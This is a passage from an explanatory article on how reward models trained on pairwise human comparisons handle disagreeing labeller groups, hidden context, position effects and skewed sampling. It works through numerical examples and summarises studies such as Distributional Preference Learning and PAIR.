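Now suppose position has no effect, but the population is split evenly between two groups with different tastes. For group 1, the reward gap between A and B is +2, so its members choose A 88% of the time. For group 2, the gap is −1, so its members choose A 27% of the time.

If half the labels come from each group, 57% of them favor A and the reward model learns a gap of 0.30. If group 1 supplies 80% of the labels, 76% favor A and the gap is 1.14, nearly four times as large. With the same penalty as before, training on the representative labels would multiply the odds of the language model writing A by 1.8, while training on the skewed labels would multiply them by almost 10.

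Yet the average of +2 and −1 is 0.5, and even the representative labels give only 0.30. A click records which response someone prefers but not how strongly, and the flattening curve again gives large gaps too little weight. Representative labelling therefore doesn't settle how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Given only single, anonymous choices between A and B, a reward model can't distinguish the three populations in the table.

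| Population | Average gap | Share choosing A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a gap of +0.30 | 0.30 | 57% | 0.30 |
| Half have +2, half have −1 | 0.50 | 57% | 0.30 |
| 65% have +2, 35% have −5 | −0.45 | 57% | 0.30 |

In the third population, A is the worse response on average because a minority dislikes it intensely. The average is a debatable target, since it assumes that one person's reward points are comparable with another's. Shirali and colleagues use the average but call the choice of target a social and policy question rather than a purely technical one.

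### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) made this argument earlier, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they followed. In one example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Information about a grant for low-income students is vital to a few users and a slight nuisance to the rest. Suppose the gap in favour of mentioning the grant is +6 for 20% of users and −1 for the other 80%. The average is +0.4, but only 41% of choices favour mentioning it, so the reward model learns a gap of −0.34 and gives lower scores to responses that mention the grant. A representative sample of users would produce the same result.

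Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons alone.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that Borda count tends to favour compromises over responses that divide people. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups judging summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward (1, against 1.33 for each of the others) but the highest Borda count. However, a reward model would put the medium summary only about 0.01 ahead, so it would treat all three as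 practically equal.

Under Borda count, a response's score also depends on what else is in the dataset. For example, the same two groups might also judge a third response, C. Group 1 prefers A to B by 2 and B to C by 2, while group 2 prefers C to B by 1. In an even mix of the groups, A beats B 57% of the time, and B beats C equally often. From those two results, a single Bradley-Terry model would predict that A beats C about 65% of the time, but the actual figure is 55%. No set of scores fits all three results, and if all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores put A only 0.17 ahead of B. Adding C nearly halves the learned gap between A and B, even though neither group's preference between them has changed.

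Selection bias can enter through the choice of comparisons even when the labellers are representative. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions about opinions, treating the answer options as competing responses. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136. These results were calculated from survey answers, not from people's comparisons of chatbot responses.

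The hidden-context analysis only partly covers presentation, because Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that response order doesn't matter. An analyst can still treat a randomised position as hidden context, because balancing the order is like mixing labellers with gaps of r + g and r − g. A fixed position doesn't fit the assumption because it always gives the same response the advantage.

Their experiment on real data looks at another part of presentation, the instructions to annotators. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains one set of comparisons judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and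 the combined model in 25.1%. Because the two sets contain different comparisons, the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The text explained 89% and 77% of the variation in the separate sets but 53% in the combined one, so the method detected the mixed instructions without any information about them. A developer could not identify the cause from this result alone, because disagreement between groups of labellers can widen the range in the same way. Still, scoring each response by the low end of its range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in one version, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model.

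### Recovering the average

Later work studies how much harm the missing information does and what extra data would supply it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe an ordinary reward model as a model of a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They measure the harm by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility a method achieves. Their model draws users at random from the population, so it has no selection bias.

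If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee the best average utility for every population. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and people pick the better response 99.3% of the time when the difference is as large as possible. In the worst case, the ratio of the best average utility to the method's is then at least 2.5, so a method may achieve only 40% of the best average. The guarantee for ordinary reward models is weaker still, and it can deteriorate without limit if training penalises drift and the comparisons pair responses in a correlated way. Typical populations may lose much less than these worst cases.

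Asking the same person to repeat a comparison could reveal how strong the preference is. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the necessary number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between the options. One of their methods estimates a person's gap from W choices of A in d repeats as

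H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0

Someone who chooses A four times out of five gets an estimate of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) − 1 = 1.08. For the two groups with gaps of +2 and −1, this estimate would average 0.35 with five repeats and 0.44 with ten, approaching the correct 0.5 as repeats increase.

The method assumes that each repeat is an independent choice. A labeller who remembers the first answer and gives it ten times supplies no more information than one who gives it once. Few existing datasets would support the method. Aiyer and Shao report that the Chatbot Arena website had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, fewer than three each on average. Repeats also do not remove a fixed position effect. If A were always on the left with g = 0.5, everyone's gap would rise by 0.5 and the estimate would approach 1.0.

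A developer who knows which group each labeller belongs to can fit a reward model for each group and average the scores, which gives (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Shirali and colleagues show that the developer can also ask one member of every group about each pair and keep only the unanimous answers. In the example, both groups choose A 24% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time. The odds of A over B among unanimous answers are e^1 to 1, and dividing the exponent by the number of groups gives exactly 0.5. But the groups disagree the other 68% of the time, and the developer has to discard those labels.

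Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of labeller with different tastes in length and trained reward models on pairs from HH-RLHF. When each pair had one label from a random type, the model agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases. With unanimous labels, agreement rose to 93.9%. They also found that recording which labels came from the same person allows a partial correction even when the types are unknown, so developers should keep labeller identifiers in the dataset.

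### What copying labels can correct

PAIR, which copies labels from underrepresented groups, addresses the mix of labellers but not how to combine their tastes. If group 1 supplies 80% of the labels, copying group 2's labels until the two groups have equal numbers of labels lowers the learned gap from 1.14 to 0.30, not to 0.5.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* tested the method on simulated people. The researchers took the 3,000 tweets from the 2023 experiment on task versions, randomly selected 12 of the 15 original labels for each, and calculated the share of those labels that called the tweet offensive. They then simulated a population with equal numbers of lenient and strict labellers, whose probability of calling a tweet offensive was lower or higher than that share by a fixed amount, from 5 to 30 percentage points.

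| Dataset | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text, on each dataset and measured its calibration error. This is the average distance between the model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of the original labellers who called it offensive. For offensive language, the error with both unbalanced datasets grew as the difference between lenient and strict labellers increased. With PAIR, the error stayed close to that of the representative dataset.

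The F1 score, which measures how well a model's yes-or-no answers match the labels, hardly differed among the four datasets, so a developer who checked only those answers would have missed the damage. The same could happen with a reward model. In the example with two groups, learned gaps of 0.30 and 1.14 both predict that A wins, so a test that counts correct winners would give both the same score.

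PAIR did not improve calibration or F1 for hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the labels. For moderate differences between the groups, the representative dataset had a larger average calibration error than the others. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of their simulation. A probability can't fall below zero, so if none of the original labellers called a tweet hate speech, a 20-point difference leaves lenient labellers at 0% and moves strict ones to 20%. The simulated population then averages 10%, but the calibration measure still uses 0% as the correct answer, which penalises a model for matching the population. PAIR's results for hate speech were more promising on tweets that had divided the original labellers fairly evenly.

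This was also a favourable test, because group membership was the only cause of the differences and the researchers knew everyone's group. They simulated each dataset only once and trained classifiers rather than reward models. The simulation did not include a presentation effect. The original labels came from five versions of the task, but the researchers pooled them before creating the lenient and strict labellers.

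### Both errors in one dataset

The next table combines the two groups with a position effect of 0.5. Without that effect, the learned gap would be 0.30 for the even mix and 1.14 for the skewed one.

| Labels from group 1 | A always on the left | Each side half the time | A always on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 1.48 | 1.11 | 0.80 |

With the even mix, always showing A on the left adds 0.32 to the gap instead of the full 0.5, because g shifts each group's gap but the model is fitted only to their combined choices. Balancing the order almost removes the position error in both rows, but leaves the skewed pool's gap far too large. A skewed pool can also hide a position effect. With A always on the right, the 80% pool gives a gap of 0.80, not far above the average of 0.5, even though the pool is skewed and the order is unbalanced.

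Careless labelling can also change the balance between the groups. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models each label as either a careful judgement or a coin flip. Suppose the labelling screen makes group 1 rush, so that 40% of its labels are coin flips, while group 2 stays careful. Group 1's share for A falls from 88% to 73%. With an even mix of the two groups and no position effect, A then gets just under 50% of the labels overall, and the learned gap is almost zero. Each group still supplies half the labels, so demographic weights would change nothing.

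No published study seems to vary both the labellers and the presentation and then train reward models on the results. The experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come close on presentation, since they steered how people compared a vehicle's moves, but they did not vary the labellers.

Wang and colleagues compared two answer formats for the same pairs of chatbot responses. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on choices scored 91.5%. Giving strong preferences more weight raised the Bradley-Terry model's score to 92.7%. The same labellers used both formats, but the training method changed along with the format, so the difference is not a pure presentation effect.
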